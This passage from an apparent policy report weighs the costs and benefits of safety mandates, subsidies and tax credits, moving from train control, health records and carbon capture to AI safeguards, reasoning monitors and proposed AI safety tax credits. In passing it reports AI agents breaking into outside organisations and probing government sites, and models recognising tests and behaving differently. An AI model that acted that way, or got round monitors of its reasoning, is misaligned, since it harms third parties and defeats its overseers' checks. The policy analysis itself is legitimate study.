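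Congress could have written a cheaper mandate. In 2012 the regulator removed the requirement from about 10,000 miles of track and estimated that the savings outweighed the added risk. Some commuter railroads already had equipment that prevented train collisions, but the law gave the regulator little freedom to accept alternatives. Ellig, an economist at the Mercatus Center, found that the hearings and committee reports on the law contained no analysis of its costs, its benefits or other ways to improve safety.

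### Electronic health records

In 2008 only 9.4% of American hospitals had adopted electronic health records, according to *Forecasting the Maturation of Electronic Health Record Functions Among US Hospitals*. The HITECH Act, part of the 2009 economic stimulus, offered hospitals and doctors money to adopt them. Applicants had to install a certified system and show "meaningful use" of it, which at first meant meeting 15 core objectives. According to *Association of the Meaningful Use Electronic Health Record Incentive Program*, from 2015 the government also reduced nonparticipants' payments from Medicare and Medicaid, the main public insurance programmes for older and poorer Americans.

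Hospitals could legally keep their paper records and accept the lower payments, so HITECH was strictly a subsidy combined with a later penalty for not adopting the practice, although a hospital that relied on Medicare might have felt it had no choice. *The digital divide among U.S. Hospitals delivering health services* reports that the programme paid $21.8 billion to hospitals, 98% of which took part, and $16.2 billion to doctors' offices and other office-based providers, 60% of which took part.

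By 2015, 83.8% of hospitals had electronic records. To find out how much of this increase was due to HITECH, Adler-Milstein and Jha (2017) compared short-stay general hospitals, the only ones eligible for the money, with ineligible hospitals before and after the payments began. Fierce Healthcare reported the following results.

| Yearly rise in the share of hospitals with electronic records | 2008–2010 | 2011–2015 | Change |
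|---|---|---|---|
| Eligible hospitals | 3.2 points | 14.2 points | +11.0 points |
| Ineligible hospitals | 0.1 points | 3.3 points | +3.2 points |
| **Difference in change** | | | **+7.8 points** |

If adoption at eligible hospitals would otherwise have sped up by the same 3.2 points a year, HITECH added 7.8 points a year, or 39 points over five years, slightly more than half of the increase in that period. Without HITECH, adoption would have risen by 6.4 points a year and taken about six years longer to reach the same level. HITECH may therefore have mainly made adoption happen sooner.

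Adler-Milstein and Jha acknowledged, in remarks quoted by Healthcare Innovation, that they could not separate the effect of the payments from that of the rest of the programme, which included regional support centres and software certification. Hospitals may also have been responding to the payment cuts they knew would begin in 2015. The two groups were different kinds of hospital, so they might have adopted records at different speeds anyway.

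Evidence from Ohio suggests that the payments mattered less in the long run. *Perspectives on Challenges and Opportunities for Interoperability* cites a 2021 survey of hospitals and practices eligible for payments through the state's Medicaid programme. Of those that had received a payment, 96% used electronic records, compared with 91% of those that had not. Among ineligible providers, the figure was 72%. Some of those without a Medicaid payment may have received money through Medicare, so the survey probably understates the effect of HITECH as a whole.

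A rough calculation shows how large the benefits of the hospital payments had to be. About 98% of hospitals took part. If 39% of all hospitals adopted electronic records because of HITECH, and payments were similar across hospitals, about $8.7 billion of the $21.8 billion went to those hospitals. The other $13.1 billion was a transfer to hospitals that would have adopted records by 2015 anyway, but the government still had to raise it. If each dollar raised caused an economic loss of 30 cents, raising the full $21.8 billion caused a loss of about $6.5 billion.

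If $8.7 billion was just enough to persuade the additional hospitals, earlier adoption had to bring at least $15.2 billion in external benefits. That minimum would be lower if some of these hospitals would have accepted less money, and higher if the threat of payment cuts made hospitals adopt records at a cost well above what they received.

Research on the benefits of electronic health records is inconclusive. *Association of Electronic Health Record Use Above Meaningful Use Thresholds* reports fairly strong evidence that electronic records make care safer, although many of the studies compared hospitals with full systems to hospitals with almost none. Meeting the programme's standards did not affect spending per patient. *The Impact of Health Information Sharing on Hospital Costs* describes most studies of health information technology as favourable, but one found no effect on quality or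 cost and another found higher costs.

The conditions attached to the money may have limited the benefits. Hospitals received the money for completing specified tasks, such as collecting data and adopting secure email, whether or not patients were better off. Critics called this a "check the box" programme, and it did little to get hospitals to share records with one another. Adler-Milstein told Medical Xpress (2017) that HITECH might not yet feel like money well spent but would within a decade.

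### Carbon capture at power plants

In 2024 the EPA set limits on carbon dioxide from the coal plants that would stay open longest and from new gas plants that would run most of the time. It based the limits on capturing 90% of a plant's emissions and storing them underground, but plants could meet the limits by any method. The government was already subsidising carbon capture through the 45Q tax credit, which Congress had enlarged in 2022. When the EPA estimated what the rule would cost plants, it assumed they would claim the credit.

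The following estimates from EPA (2024) cover 2024 to 2047, in 2019 dollars. They discount future amounts at 4.5% a year.

| Estimated cost of the power plant rule | Amount |
|---|---|
| Resources used to comply | $25.2 billion |
| Change in tax credits, other taxes and interest payments | −$21.9 billion |
| **Net cost to the power industry** | **$3.3 billion** |

Transfers, mainly tax credits, would have covered about 87% of the resource cost. Whether to subtract the credit became a legal dispute when the EPA proposed to repeal the rule in 2025. Clean Air Task Force and NRDC (2025), two environmental groups, argued that the agency had to take 45Q into account. They were right for estimating what power companies could afford. But $3.3 billion understates the cost to society, because it leaves out most of the work and equipment that the rule required.

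The EPA avoided that error in its model of the whole economy, which put the cost at $19.9 billion through 2047. But the model assumed that the government would balance its budget with lump-sum payments from households, which do not depend on income, so it left out most of the cost of raising money for the credits through ordinary taxes. At a cost of 30 cents per dollar raised, the $21.9 billion in transfers would add $6.6 billion. This is an upper estimate because some of the transfers were interest payments, not public money.

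The estimated benefits were much larger. EPA (2025) calculated that repeal would save up to $19 billion over about two decades. According to The Buckeye Institute (2025), a think tank that favoured repeal, the EPA estimated in the same analysis that repeal would eliminate $130 billion in health benefits, because power plants would also emit more of the pollutants that form fine particles and ozone. The estimated net loss from repeal was $110 billion. E&E News noted that the EPA had assigned no value to the reduction in carbon dioxide, which was the purpose of the rule.

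Without any public money or private benefit, companies would have needed a subsidy equal to the full $25.2 billion to comply voluntarily. Counting the tax loss, the external benefit would then have to be at least $32.7 billion to meet the test. The test would still be met if the health benefits were almost three-quarters smaller. This comparison is approximate because the cost and benefit figures come from analyses done a year apart. The climate benefit would add to the margin. The EPA projected in 2024 that the rule would prevent 1,382 million metric tons of carbon dioxide emissions by 2047. That is about $18 of resources per ton, or more if later tons are discounted like later dollars.

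The Buckeye Institute objected that the $130 billion figure depended on full compliance with a rule that the EPA now considered infeasible. The R Street Institute, which favours market-based policies, argued that the EPA had probably also underestimated the costs, noting that the country's network of carbon dioxide pipelines had barely grown despite the tax credit. If plants could not capture carbon on time, some would have closed or run less. That would still have reduced pollution, but replacing their electricity could have cost more than the EPA expected.

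The Sabin Center for Climate Change Law at Columbia University, which supported the rule, argued that experience at two working projects, Boundary Dam in Canada and Petra Nova in Texas, had already made carbon capture cheaper. Resources for the Future's *Hidden Costs of Repealing EPA's Carbon Pollution Standards* concluded that repeal would fail a cost-benefit test even with newer forecasts of electricity demand and Congress's 2025 changes to energy tax credits. It also cited an earlier comparison of several models, which predicted that the rule would raise electricity prices by 2.2% in 2040.

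These predictions were never tested under the rule. Chemnick (2026) reported in *Power plant repeal* that industry insiders expected the EPA to justify repeal by questioning whether carbon capture was practical for coal plants. According to the EPA's *Greenhouse Gas Standards and Guidelines for Fossil Fuel-Fired Power Plants*, the agency signed a partial repeal on 14 September 2026 and proposed to repeal the rest. No plant had been required to capture carbon by then, so adoption up to that date is better evidence of the tax credit's effect than of the rule's.

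### Public money and the cost of the mandate

According to official estimates, the heavily subsidised carbon capture rule was worth its cost, but the train control mandate, which most railroads paid for themselves, was not. The tax credit made carbon capture look much cheaper to the power industry than it was for society. But the health benefits alone were large enough to justify the full cost if the EPA was right that plants could comply. Train control received little public money, so its cost was not hidden in the same way. The regulator published an estimate of that cost in the first years of the programme, after Congress had already made the system compulsory.

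Electronic health records are harder to classify. The payments clearly sped up adoption, but a large share went to hospitals that would have adopted records anyway, and researchers disagree about how much patients gained. If the program cost more than it was worth, the reason may be that it paid too many hospitals and rewarded the wrong tasks, not that the records themselves were too expensive.

A charge might have done better in some of these cases. If the government had charged railroads for the expected harm from the accidents that train control prevents, they would have owed $674 million over 20 years under the regulator's estimate. They would have paid the charge on most lines and installed the system only where accidents were likely or harmful enough to justify it, if there were any such lines. For carbon capture, a charge on each ton emitted would also have given plants outside the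 rule a reason to cut their emissions. Congress tried neither charge, so these are predictions from theory, and the savings might have been much smaller in practice.

People injured in train accidents could sue the railroads long before 2008, but the railroads still did not install train control widely. They may have expected to pay for too little of the harm. By the regulator's figures, however, even if they had expected to pay for all of it, spending $13.2 billion on train control would have saved them at most $674 million in damages, so they would have had good reason to leave most of their lines unequipped.

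## What do AI safety practices cost, and how well are their benefits known?

Governments have forecast the cost of some broad compliance duties, and Anthropic has measured how much extra computing one of its safeguards needs, but cost estimates for some other practices are close to guesswork. Most evidence of benefits comes from tests. The regulator that estimated the benefits of automatic train braking could look up how often trains crash, but nobody has a comparable record for AI.

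### Audits and compliance duties

When it proposed the AI Act, the European Commission forecast in its *Executive Summary of the Impact Assessment Report* (2021) that businesses and public authorities would spend a total of €100 million to €500 million by 2025 to comply. That was up to 4% or 5% of investment in high-risk AI, such as software that decides who gets into a school. Verifying compliance could cost another 2% to 5%. The Commission described benefits such as greater safety and public trust but did not quantify them.

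The European Commission's *Impact assessment / Proposal for a Regulation laying down requirements for Artificial Intelligence* gives costs per application. Compliance would cost a one-time €6,000 to €7,000 plus a recurring €5,000 to €8,000, and verification would cost €3,000 to €7,500. The Commission's Regulatory Scrutiny Board, which reviews such assessments, gave a draft of the assessment a negative opinion.

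The Center for Data Innovation, a think tank, used the same research to reach an estimate at least 60 times the Commission's, which Mueller announced in *AI Act Would Cost the EU Economy €31 Billion Over 5 Years*. The research, a study for the Commission led by the Brussels think tank CEPS, put compliance costs at 17% of investment for a company that was not already doing any of the required work. The CEPS researchers replied in *Clarifying the costs for the EU's AI Act* (2021) that the center had probably applied the 17% to all AI investment. They had assumed that the main duties would cover only 10% of systems and that many companies already did part of the work.

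Correcting only the share of AI systems counted as high-risk would reduce the €31 billion estimate to about €3 billion. But the correct share is uncertain. The European Commission expected it to be between 5% and 15%, and in late 2025 was still preparing guidelines on which systems count as high-risk.

Estimates from a single California agency changed almost as much. The California Privacy Protection Agency's *Standardized Regulatory Impact Assessment Summary* (2024) covers draft rules on cybersecurity audits, privacy risk assessments and automated decisions about consumers. The agency expected about 52,000 businesses to spend $3.5 billion in the first year, including $2.0 billion on the audits. It then narrowed the rules and, in its *Final Statement of Reasons*, lowered its ten-year cost estimate from $9.7 billion to $4.8 billion.

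Part of that fall came from real changes, such as applying the rules on automated decisions to only 10% of the businesses. Another part came from a new assumption, which saved no business any money. The agency had allowed 30% fewer audit hours for businesses that already followed a recognised security framework. It now applied that reduction to every business, because existing law already required reasonable security.

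The agency estimated a dollar value for only one benefit, the cybercrime losses that businesses would avoid. Its ten-year estimate rose from $186 billion to $282 billion even as the rules became narrower, and the benefit per dollar of cost rose from about $19 to $58. The agency attributed the increase to the cumulative effect of the audits once all were in place. But if every business already follows a security framework, an audit should usually find less to improve, which would lower the benefit as well as the cost.

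Most of these benefits also go to the businesses themselves. A business that could gain $58 for every dollar it spent would hardly need a mandate, so either thousands of businesses are missing a very profitable investment or the estimate is too high. The agency also considered stricter rules, which would have raised the first-year cost to $6.4 billion, but it lacked the information to estimate the extra benefits.

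None of these figures is a good guide to the cost of auditing a frontier developer. The European estimate covers high-risk applications, and legislators added the duties for general-purpose models later. A typical business under the Californian rules, which does not train frontier models, would pay $6,058 to $63,133 at first and $19,750 a year afterwards. The Commission assumed that auditing a company's quality management system would cost €1,000 to €2,000 a day. At those rates, five auditors working for 60 days would cost €300,000 to €600,000, far less than the invented $4 million fee in the first example. Specialists who can assess a frontier model may charge much more.

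### The computing cost of misuse safeguards

Anthropic has published unusually precise figures for its classifiers, which are separate models that screen conversations and block dangerous ones. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) reports that they increased the computing needed to answer users by 23.7%. The researchers estimated this from a random sample of queries to Anthropic's chatbot, using estimated costs for each unit of text the models read or wrote. The classifiers also raised the share of ordinary conversations refused by 0.38 percentage points, or about 19 in a sample of 5,000.

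A year later, Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* reported that the successor added about 1% to computing and refused 0.05% of harmless queries. The main reduction in computing came from running a very light check on every conversation and a heavier one only on those it flagged. The light check reuses calculations that the main model has already made. One intermediate version increased computing by 50%, so the overhead did not fall steadily.

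An improvement of this size can reverse the case for a mandate. Suppose developer A from the earlier examples spends $100 million a year on answering users, and a classifier brings $4 million in private benefit and $12 million in external benefit. All of these figures except the two overheads are invented.

| | 23.7% overhead | 1% overhead |
|---|---|---|
| Cost of the classifier per year | $23.7M | $1M |
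| Private and external benefits | $16M | $16M |
| **Net gain to society** | **−$7.7M** | **+$15M** |
| Minimum subsidy | $19.7M | None |

A legislature that relied on the 2025 figure would reject the classifier as too expensive. With the later figure, A would adopt the classifier without a mandate or subsidy. A law that prescribed the first design could also have kept developers paying the higher cost after a better design appeared.

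The two percentages aren't perfectly comparable. The 1% estimate assumes the traffic of Claude Opus 4, a later model, and the same classifier adds a smaller percentage to the cost of a model that is more expensive to run. Both figures also leave out development costs, including the engineers' design work and the more than 1,700 hours Anthropic's testers spent trying to defeat the new system. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026), the technical paper on the successor, compares four versions of the system and rates the final one best on computing cost. A developer that copied the published design would avoid some of the research expense.

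### The monitorability tax

The efficiency lost by keeping a model's written reasoning readable, which Delaney and colleagues call the "monitorability tax", is much less certain. For an Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS) report, they informally asked a mixed group of technical AI safety specialists how much more efficient models would be without readable reasoning once AI reached roughly human-level general ability. The median guess was tenfold, but the answers varied enormously. They acknowledged that nobody could know until models without readable reasoning outperformed the best models with it.

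If A spent $100 million a year on computing for readable models and the gain were tenfold, it could get the same results for $10 million by abandoning readability, so the tax would be $90 million a year. The tax would be about $67 million for a threefold gain and $9 million for a 10% gain. One of the researchers guessed that developers would probably abandon readable reasoning if the gain exceeded about threefold. A mandate could still prevent that, but its benefits would have to be very large to justify the cost.

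OpenAI uses the same term for a different and probably much smaller burden, the extra computing or slight loss of ability from using a smaller model that reasons for longer. It compared models that already reason in words, so its results can't confirm or refute the tenfold guess, which is about giving up a different kind of model. OpenAI also trained each size of model only once, tested mainly mathematics, science and coding, and did not count the time users would spend waiting.

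### Who produces the estimates

Companies that expect a mandate have a reason to overstate its cost. *€31bn cost on Europe's Innovators*, a Parliament Magazine article critical of the AI Act, cites a study by the German AI Association, a trade body, that put annual operating costs at €300,000. The Commission estimated a recurring cost of at most €8,000 per application. The two estimates may not measure the same thing, since one company can have several applications and may also need a quality management system. CEPS estimated that such a system would cost €193,000 to €330,000 to set up and €71,400 a year to maintain, but only companies that didn't already have one would face these costs.

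A developer that has already adopted a safeguard may prefer to report a low cost, because it wants customers to think its products are safe and affordable. Anthropic produced both of its classifier figures itself. Regulators have a similar interest in making their rules look cheap, and the Californian agency based several of its revised estimates on its own "knowledge and expertise".

Even honest cost figures from volunteers can mislead, because developers that adopt a practice without being paid are likely to be those that find it cheap or gain most from it. If developer A volunteered and published its cost of $10 million, a legislature might assume that developer B faced the same cost, when B would have to spend $30 million.

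### Evidence that harm falls

The table sets the published cost estimates beside the evidence that each practice reduces harm.

| Practice | Who estimated the cost, and how | Cost | Evidence on harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU duties for high-risk AI | European Commission, forecast before the law passed | €100M–€500M in total by 2025, plus verification | Benefits described in words |
| Californian cybersecurity audits | California Privacy Protection Agency, from labour costs and expected hours | $3.4B over ten years | Forecast fall in cybercrime losses |
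| First misuse classifiers | *Constitutional Classifiers*, from sampled queries | 23.7% more computing | Developer's own tests |
| Successor classifiers | Anthropic, for one model's traffic | About 1% more computing | Developer's own tests |
| Readable reasoning in current models | OpenAI, by comparing models of different sizes | Extra computing or slightly less ability | Developer's own tests |
| Readable reasoning in future models | IAPS researchers, informal survey | Median guess of ten times the computing | Tests on current models only |

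No practice in the table has a measured effect on real incidents. The Californian forecast comes closest, but the agency made it before any business had completed a required audit.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a review of the science, has tables of 23 practices for analysing or reducing risk, from audits to staged releases. The tables describe each practice and often its users, but they don't estimate how many incidents any practice prevents. They omit technical safeguards such as content filters. An earlier update, the *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025), concluded that such safeguards can reduce specific vulnerabilities, but that their overall effectiveness "remains uncertain". It attributed this to a shortage of shared measures of how well they work in practice.

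Test results are fairly encouraging for classifiers and readable reasoning. Anthropic's classifiers blocked most of the harmful requests in its tests. OpenAI ran 13 evaluations in 24 environments and found that, in almost every setting, an overseer who could read a model's reasoning predicted misbehaviour much better than one who saw only its actions and answers. But reasoning was a poor predictor in one test of whether models were trying to please the user. OpenAI warns that its tests may not be realistic enough to predict how well monitoring would work in ordinary use.

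Tests of a model's abilities can show that it is dangerous, but they make people safer only if the developer responds. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* adds that models increasingly recognise when they are being tested and may then behave differently. It also warns that outside testers who find no problem may have had too little time or access to find one.

The benefit of an audit also depends on whether the developer fixes what it finds. If an audit finds half of the serious weaknesses and the developer fixes 80% of those, 40% of all the serious weaknesses are fixed. A study that measured only how many weaknesses auditors found would overstate the benefit. The review's tables give no measured effect on incidents or test results for audits, safety cases (structured arguments that a system is safe enough) or commitments to add safeguards as models improve.

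Some practices act directly on real misuse. For example, AI companies frequently close accounts they catch being used for crime, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*. But a count of closed accounts would not measure how much crime the closures prevented, because some users would switch to another account or another company's model.

The review recommends several independent layers of protection, much as people combine vaccines, masks and hand-washing against disease. If two safeguards each miss 10% of dangerous requests and their failures are unrelated, only 1% get past both. If both miss the same requests, the second safeguard adds cost but no protection. Before requiring another layer, a legislature would need to know how well it works alongside the existing ones, which cannot be learned by testing each safeguard separately.

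Accident records are unlikely to show how much a practice reduces the risk of catastrophe. In an earlier example, the practice reduced A's yearly chance of a $12 billion accident from 0.15% to 0.05%. Five developers with A's risk would average one such accident about every 133 years without the practice and every 400 years with it, so a decade with no accident would be likely either way. Smaller incidents are more common and could provide more evidence, if developers reported them consistently and the same weaknesses caused both small incidents and catastrophes.

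Keeping AI reasoning readable might even increase the danger. One of the IAPS researchers worries that if developers did so for a few years and then all stopped, they could apply large stocks of computing power to the newly permitted designs and cause a sudden jump in capabilities. The researcher still tentatively favours keeping reasoning readable.

### What developers do without payment

In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The next month, OpenAI announced that it had paused some training of its latest models for two weeks, according to *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (Axios, 2026). After its own models breached three organisations during evaluations, Anthropic announced in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) that it had suspended outside cybersecurity evaluations and paused its riskier training environments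 for several weeks. OpenAI paused training again in September after further incidents, and said it would resume only when it was confident in additional safeguards, according to *OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models After Agents Probed Government Sites* (Associated Press, 2026).

No government paid for these pauses. If the companies considered only their own interests, they must have expected to gain at least as much as the pauses would cost, perhaps by avoiding lawsuits, further break-ins or stricter regulation. So the private benefit of a safety practice can be substantial, at least after an embarrassing incident. That benefit was probably smaller before the incidents, when a pause could have prevented them.

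The pauses are weak evidence on most other questions. They don't show how much harm the companies prevented, or whether the companies would have paused long enough to protect everyone else. If A pauses at a cost of $5 million, it probably expects a private benefit of at least that much, but the external benefit could be ten times as large or close to zero. The companies may also have acted partly out of concern for other people, in which case the pauses are weaker evidence of their commercial interests.

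Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, which Anthropic (2026) describes as a voluntary framework for reducing catastrophic risks, originally committed the company to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level of capability. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* explains that version 3.0, released on 24 February 2026, substantially changed the policy, which no longer contains this pledge. According to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*, an executive said it made little sense to make commitments alone "if competitors are blazing ahead". Firstpost's *Anthropic no longer bound by its own AI safety pauses* reports that Anthropic also cited a lack of effective regulation.

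This explanation fits the earlier argument that a developer loses more by taking a precaution alone than alongside its rivals. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) now has an appendix on commitments related to competitors. If rivals account for most of the cost, a mandate that covered all of them would cost Anthropic much less than its old pledge. But a company that simply didn't want to pause could give the same explanation, and we can't tell from Anthropic's statements how much of the cost comes from rivals.

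The change also shows how easily a developer can withdraw a voluntary promise. Anthropic's version history lists three more revisions by 26 May, although revisions can also strengthen a policy. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz reports in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that many close observers thought Anthropic had broken its commitments, and that some now considered such promises from any AI company worthless. Calling them worthless goes too far, since Anthropic paused some of its work in August even without the pledge. But that pause covered particular activities for a few weeks, while the original promise could have halted a new model for as long as its safeguards were inadequate.

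## What would tax credits for AI safety achieve?

A tax credit for AI safety would let a developer subtract part of its safety spending from its tax bill. The most detailed American proposal would cover a quarter of that spending. A credit of that size would change a developer's decisions only about practices that nearly pay for themselves, so it would do little to encourage practices that mainly protect other people.

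### The American proposals

*AI Security Tax Incentive*, by the US advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, proposes a 25% tax credit for developers' spending on "AI security research and responsible development". To claim it, a developer would have to spend more on this research than the year before, publish its findings (with redactions for security) and maintain a public responsible scaling policy, as Anthropic does. The credit would cover research in eight areas, including protection against hackers, alignment with human values, data privacy, fairness and human-AI collaboration. The Treasury and the Internal Revenue Service would run the credit, which would expire after ten years.

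The proposal doesn't make clear whether the credit covers all of this spending or only the increase. In *AI Security Tax Incentives*, the same group's explanation of the plan, Haykel gives a hypothetical example in which a developer spends $40 million on qualifying research and receives 25% of the whole amount, or $10 million. The previous year's spending therefore only determines whether the developer qualifies. But Haykel also writes that this rule stops the credit from subsidising existing spending, which would be true only if the credit covered just the increase.

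The difference is large. Suppose a developer spent $40 million last year.

| Spending this year | Credit on all spending | Credit on the increase only |
|---|---|---|
| $40M | $0 | $0 |
| $41M | $10.25M | $0.25M |
| $50M | $12.5M | $2.5M |

The existing federal research credit works more like the last column. According to *Research and development tax rules for AI companies*, the credit covers up to 20% of spending above a base amount, or 14% under a simplified method.

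Haykel also describes the $10 million as income that the developer would not pay tax on. At the federal corporate rate of 21%, that would save the developer only $2.1 million, whereas a true credit would save it the full $10 million. The calculations below assume a true credit. Haykel suggests that the government could pay the credit in cash to developers that make a loss, or let them transfer it to another company.

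Eyal-Cohen and Arbel propose three tax measures in *Racing to Safety*, a 2026 law review article: a credit for AI safety research, a tax incentive for consumers to buy secure AI products, and taking back tax benefits from unsafe developers to fund public safety work. They estimate that AI companies spend tens to hundreds of times more on making their systems powerful than on making them safe. In their view, a credit can make safety research profitable without making other AI research unprofitable.

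Taking back tax benefits would work like a charge for skipping a safety practice. Suppose a developer saves $20 million a year through ordinary research tax relief and would lose that relief if it skipped a practice that costs it a net $6 million. It would adopt the practice, and taxpayers would pay nothing extra. But a developer that claimed little tax relief would lose little by skipping the practice.

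### Rewards instead of mandates

In *Catalytic Regulation*, Arbel (2026) groups tax credits with other rewards, such as preference in government purchasing and a presidential medal for safety research. He argues that Congress has little interest in mandates, while rewards impose no compliance costs. Rewards could also help prepare for later mandates, because researchers don't yet know which practices would make advanced models safe. Once developers had established good practices, courts could treat those practices as the standard of reasonable care.

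Arbel's main precedent is the Orphan Drug Act of 1983, which gave drug companies a tax credit for work on rare diseases. These companies already had plenty of money, as the largest AI developers do, but he argues that the credit changed how they spent additional money. Regulators approved hundreds of drugs for rare diseases in the following decades. However, the act also protected each drug from direct competition for seven years, and companies would have developed some of the drugs anyway, so the number of approvals overstates the credit's effect.

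His evidence for awards has a similar weakness. Workplaces in a federal safety recognition programme have injury rates about 50% below their industry averages, but workplaces that are already safe are more likely to join.

Arbel's political argument has some support. According to Axios, Republicans had almost no interest in new AI rules, so Americans for Responsible Innovation lobbied them to put its proposed tax credit in the budget reconciliation package. The law Congress passed in July 2025 instead let companies deduct all domestic research costs immediately, which helps research on more powerful models as much as research on safety.

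No member of Congress appears to have introduced a credit for AI safety research by December 2026. The AI tax bills of that year had other aims:

- The AI Workforce Training Act, which BillTrack50's *AI Workforce Training Act* (2026) summarises, would give employers a 30% credit for training staff in AI, up to $2,500 per employee.
- A bill from the Office of Rep. Lieu (2026) includes a tax credit for employees' cybersecurity education.
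- A third bill would tax tokens, the small units of data that AI models process, and spend the money on jobs programmes, according to Thomson Reuters' *Experts unpack proliferating AI tax proposals*.

Mandates have also become more plausible in Congress since Arbel wrote. Reuters' *US senators weigh requiring AI giants to commit to preventing catastrophe* describes talks in September 2026 about a duty to take reasonable precautions, which government auditors would help enforce. The proposal was still unlikely to pass, partly because President Trump suggested he would not sign new rules for AI.

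### The effect on developer A

Developer A's practice costs $10 million a year and brings it $4 million of private benefit, so its minimum subsidy is $6 million. A 25% credit would pay A $2.5 million. A would still lose $3.5 million a year by adopting the practice, so the credit alone would not change its decision. To cover the minimum subsidy, the rate would have to be at least 60% for A and about 87% for developer B, which would need to spend $30 million.

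More generally, a credit makes adoption worthwhile if

private benefit ≥ (1 − credit rate) × cost.

If a safety practice costs $10 million, a 25% tax credit changes the developer's decision only if the developer's private benefit is between $7.5 million and $10 million. If the benefit is lower, the developer still declines. If it is higher, the developer would have adopted the practice anyway, and the credit only transfers public money to it. Like the minimum subsidy, the credit does not depend on how much harm the practice prevents.

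Even $2.5 million may be too high, because the credit is for research and A's practice may be mostly a running cost. Suppose A's costs are divided like those of the yearly audit in the first example, with $4 million for the auditor, $3 million for staff and computing, and $3 million for delayed releases. A could not claim the delays as an expense, so the credit would be at most $1.75 million, or $750,000 if tax officials counted only the staff and computing as research. *Tax incentives for AI safety*, a post on the forum LessWrong, suggests a broader credit or deduction that would also cover measures such as cybersecurity.

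A research credit could still help by making safeguards cheaper. Anthropic's later classifiers needed about 1% more computing, compared with 23.7% for the earlier ones, and savings like that could increase adoption more than subsidizing the expensive version would. The publication rule would let other developers benefit from such discoveries, but the developer that paid for the research would gain less from it because its rivals would get the results for free.

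Combining the credit with a weak mandate might not be enough either. If A faced Illinois's $3 million fine for a repeat violation and could claim the full $2.5 million credit, it would still save $500,000 by skipping the practice.

A credit for customers could be much more powerful. Arbel imagines a 10% credit for businesses that use AI services with a safety certificate. If A sold $500 million of certified services a year, its customers would receive $50 million in credits. A would need to capture only $6 million of that, through higher prices or extra sales, to make the practice worthwhile.

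But this would be an expensive way to get A to adopt the practice. If each dollar of tax causes 30 cents of economic loss, funding a $50 million credit would cause a $15 million loss, more than the practice's $6 million net gain. A 2% credit would cost only $10 million, but A would have to capture 60% of it to adopt the practice. Any credit would also encourage people to use more AI, which could increase whatever risk remained after certification.

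### Additionality

Additionality is the share of subsidised activity that would not have happened without the subsidy. Suppose again that a developer spent $40 million on safety research last year. This year it would spend $44 million without a credit and $50 million with one, so only $6 million of the spending is additional.

If the credit covers all $50 million, the government pays $12.5 million, or about $2.08 for each additional dollar of research, and additionality is 12%. If it covers only the $10 million increase over last year, the government pays $2.5 million, or about 42 cents per additional dollar, and additionality is 60%. A fast-growing developer would easily meet the requirement to increase spending, and in many years inflation alone might be enough to meet it.

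Studies of ordinary research credits are moderately encouraging. In a 2000 review, the economists Bronwyn Hall and John Van Reenen concluded that a dollar of tax credit led to roughly a dollar of additional research. Much of their evidence came from the American credit, which pays only for spending above a base amount, so a credit on all spending would probably achieve less per dollar. The subsidy for electronic health records did worse on a similar measure, since about 60% of the payments to hospitals went to those that would have adopted records anyway.

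A credit that covers only increases in spending has a serious drawback for a practice that a developer must pay for every year. When A first spends $10 million on the practice, it gets $2.5 million. The next year A spends another $10 million but gets nothing, because its spending is no higher than the baseline. Fixing the baseline at a past year's spending would avoid this, but over time that baseline would become a poor guide to what developers would have spent anyway.

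Covering all spending creates a different problem, because the credit then gives a company a strong reason to pass the threshold but only a weak reason to do anything expensive once it has. Suppose A already spends $40 million on other safety research and expects to spend the same this year. If it adopts the $10 million practice and the whole cost qualifies, its credit is $12.5 million, which leaves it $6.5 million better off after the practice's $6 million net cost. But if A instead spends $1 million on the cheapest research that qualifies, even if that research is useless, its credit is $10.25 million and it ends up $9.25 million better off.

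A developer could also qualify more often by moving its spending between years. A developer that spends $40 million every year never receives a credit, but one that alternates between $20 million and $60 million receives $15 million every second year for the same total spending.

### Relabelling ordinary work

A developer can also raise its reported safety spending without doing more safety work. Many of the eight research areas overlap with ordinary product development. For example, engineers who make a chatbot more reliable for paying customers may also be doing research on robustness. If A reclassified $20 million of that work as safety research, it could gain $5 million in credits.

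Companies have relabelled spending in response to other research incentives. China cut the income tax rate from 25% to 15% for companies that spent more than a set share of sales on research and met other conditions. In a 2021 study, Chen, Liu, Suárez Serrato and Xu estimated that relabelling accounted for about 24% of the research spending companies reported, though real research also increased. Like the American proposal, the Chinese rule gives companies a large reward for passing a threshold.

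Safety work may be harder to distinguish from other work in AI than in most industries. Arbel acknowledges that scores on many safety tests rise as models become more capable, even without any safety work. An earlier abstract of the tax proposal, reproduced in part in TaxProf Blog's *Eyal & Arbel* (2025), contains a complaint about "safety-washing" by AI companies, meaning efforts that look like safety work but reduce little risk.

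Arbel replies that developers already spend as much as they want on more powerful models, so it would be irrational for them to design elaborate schemes to divert a modest subsidy to that work, especially at the risk of bad publicity. This reasonably answers the worry that the credit would speed up dangerous research, but it is less convincing about relabelling, which may need no elaborate scheme. A developer's tax department only has to decide that a doubtful project counts as safety research, and each $10 million it reclassifies is worth $2.5 million. Eyal-Cohen and Arbel would use attestation and audits to limit this, but an auditor can't tell from the accounts whether the research made anyone safer.

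### Subsidies in a race between developers

A subsidy can also change how developers compete. Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager (2023), in *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI*, model developers that buy computing power and divide it between making their AI perform better and making it safer. For each developer,

performance = B × P^β

safety = A × S^α ÷ performance^θ,

where P and S are the amounts of computing used for performance and safety. In these equations, A and B measure how productive the developer is at each task, and α and β measure how much extra computing helps. The size of θ determines how much harder it is to make a better-performing system safe.

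A developer's chance of winning the race is its share of total performance. Its chance of not causing a disaster is safety ÷ (1 + safety). The winner gets a prize unless there is a disaster, in which case every developer suffers a loss. In the main version of the model, any developer can cause a disaster, while in another only the winner can.

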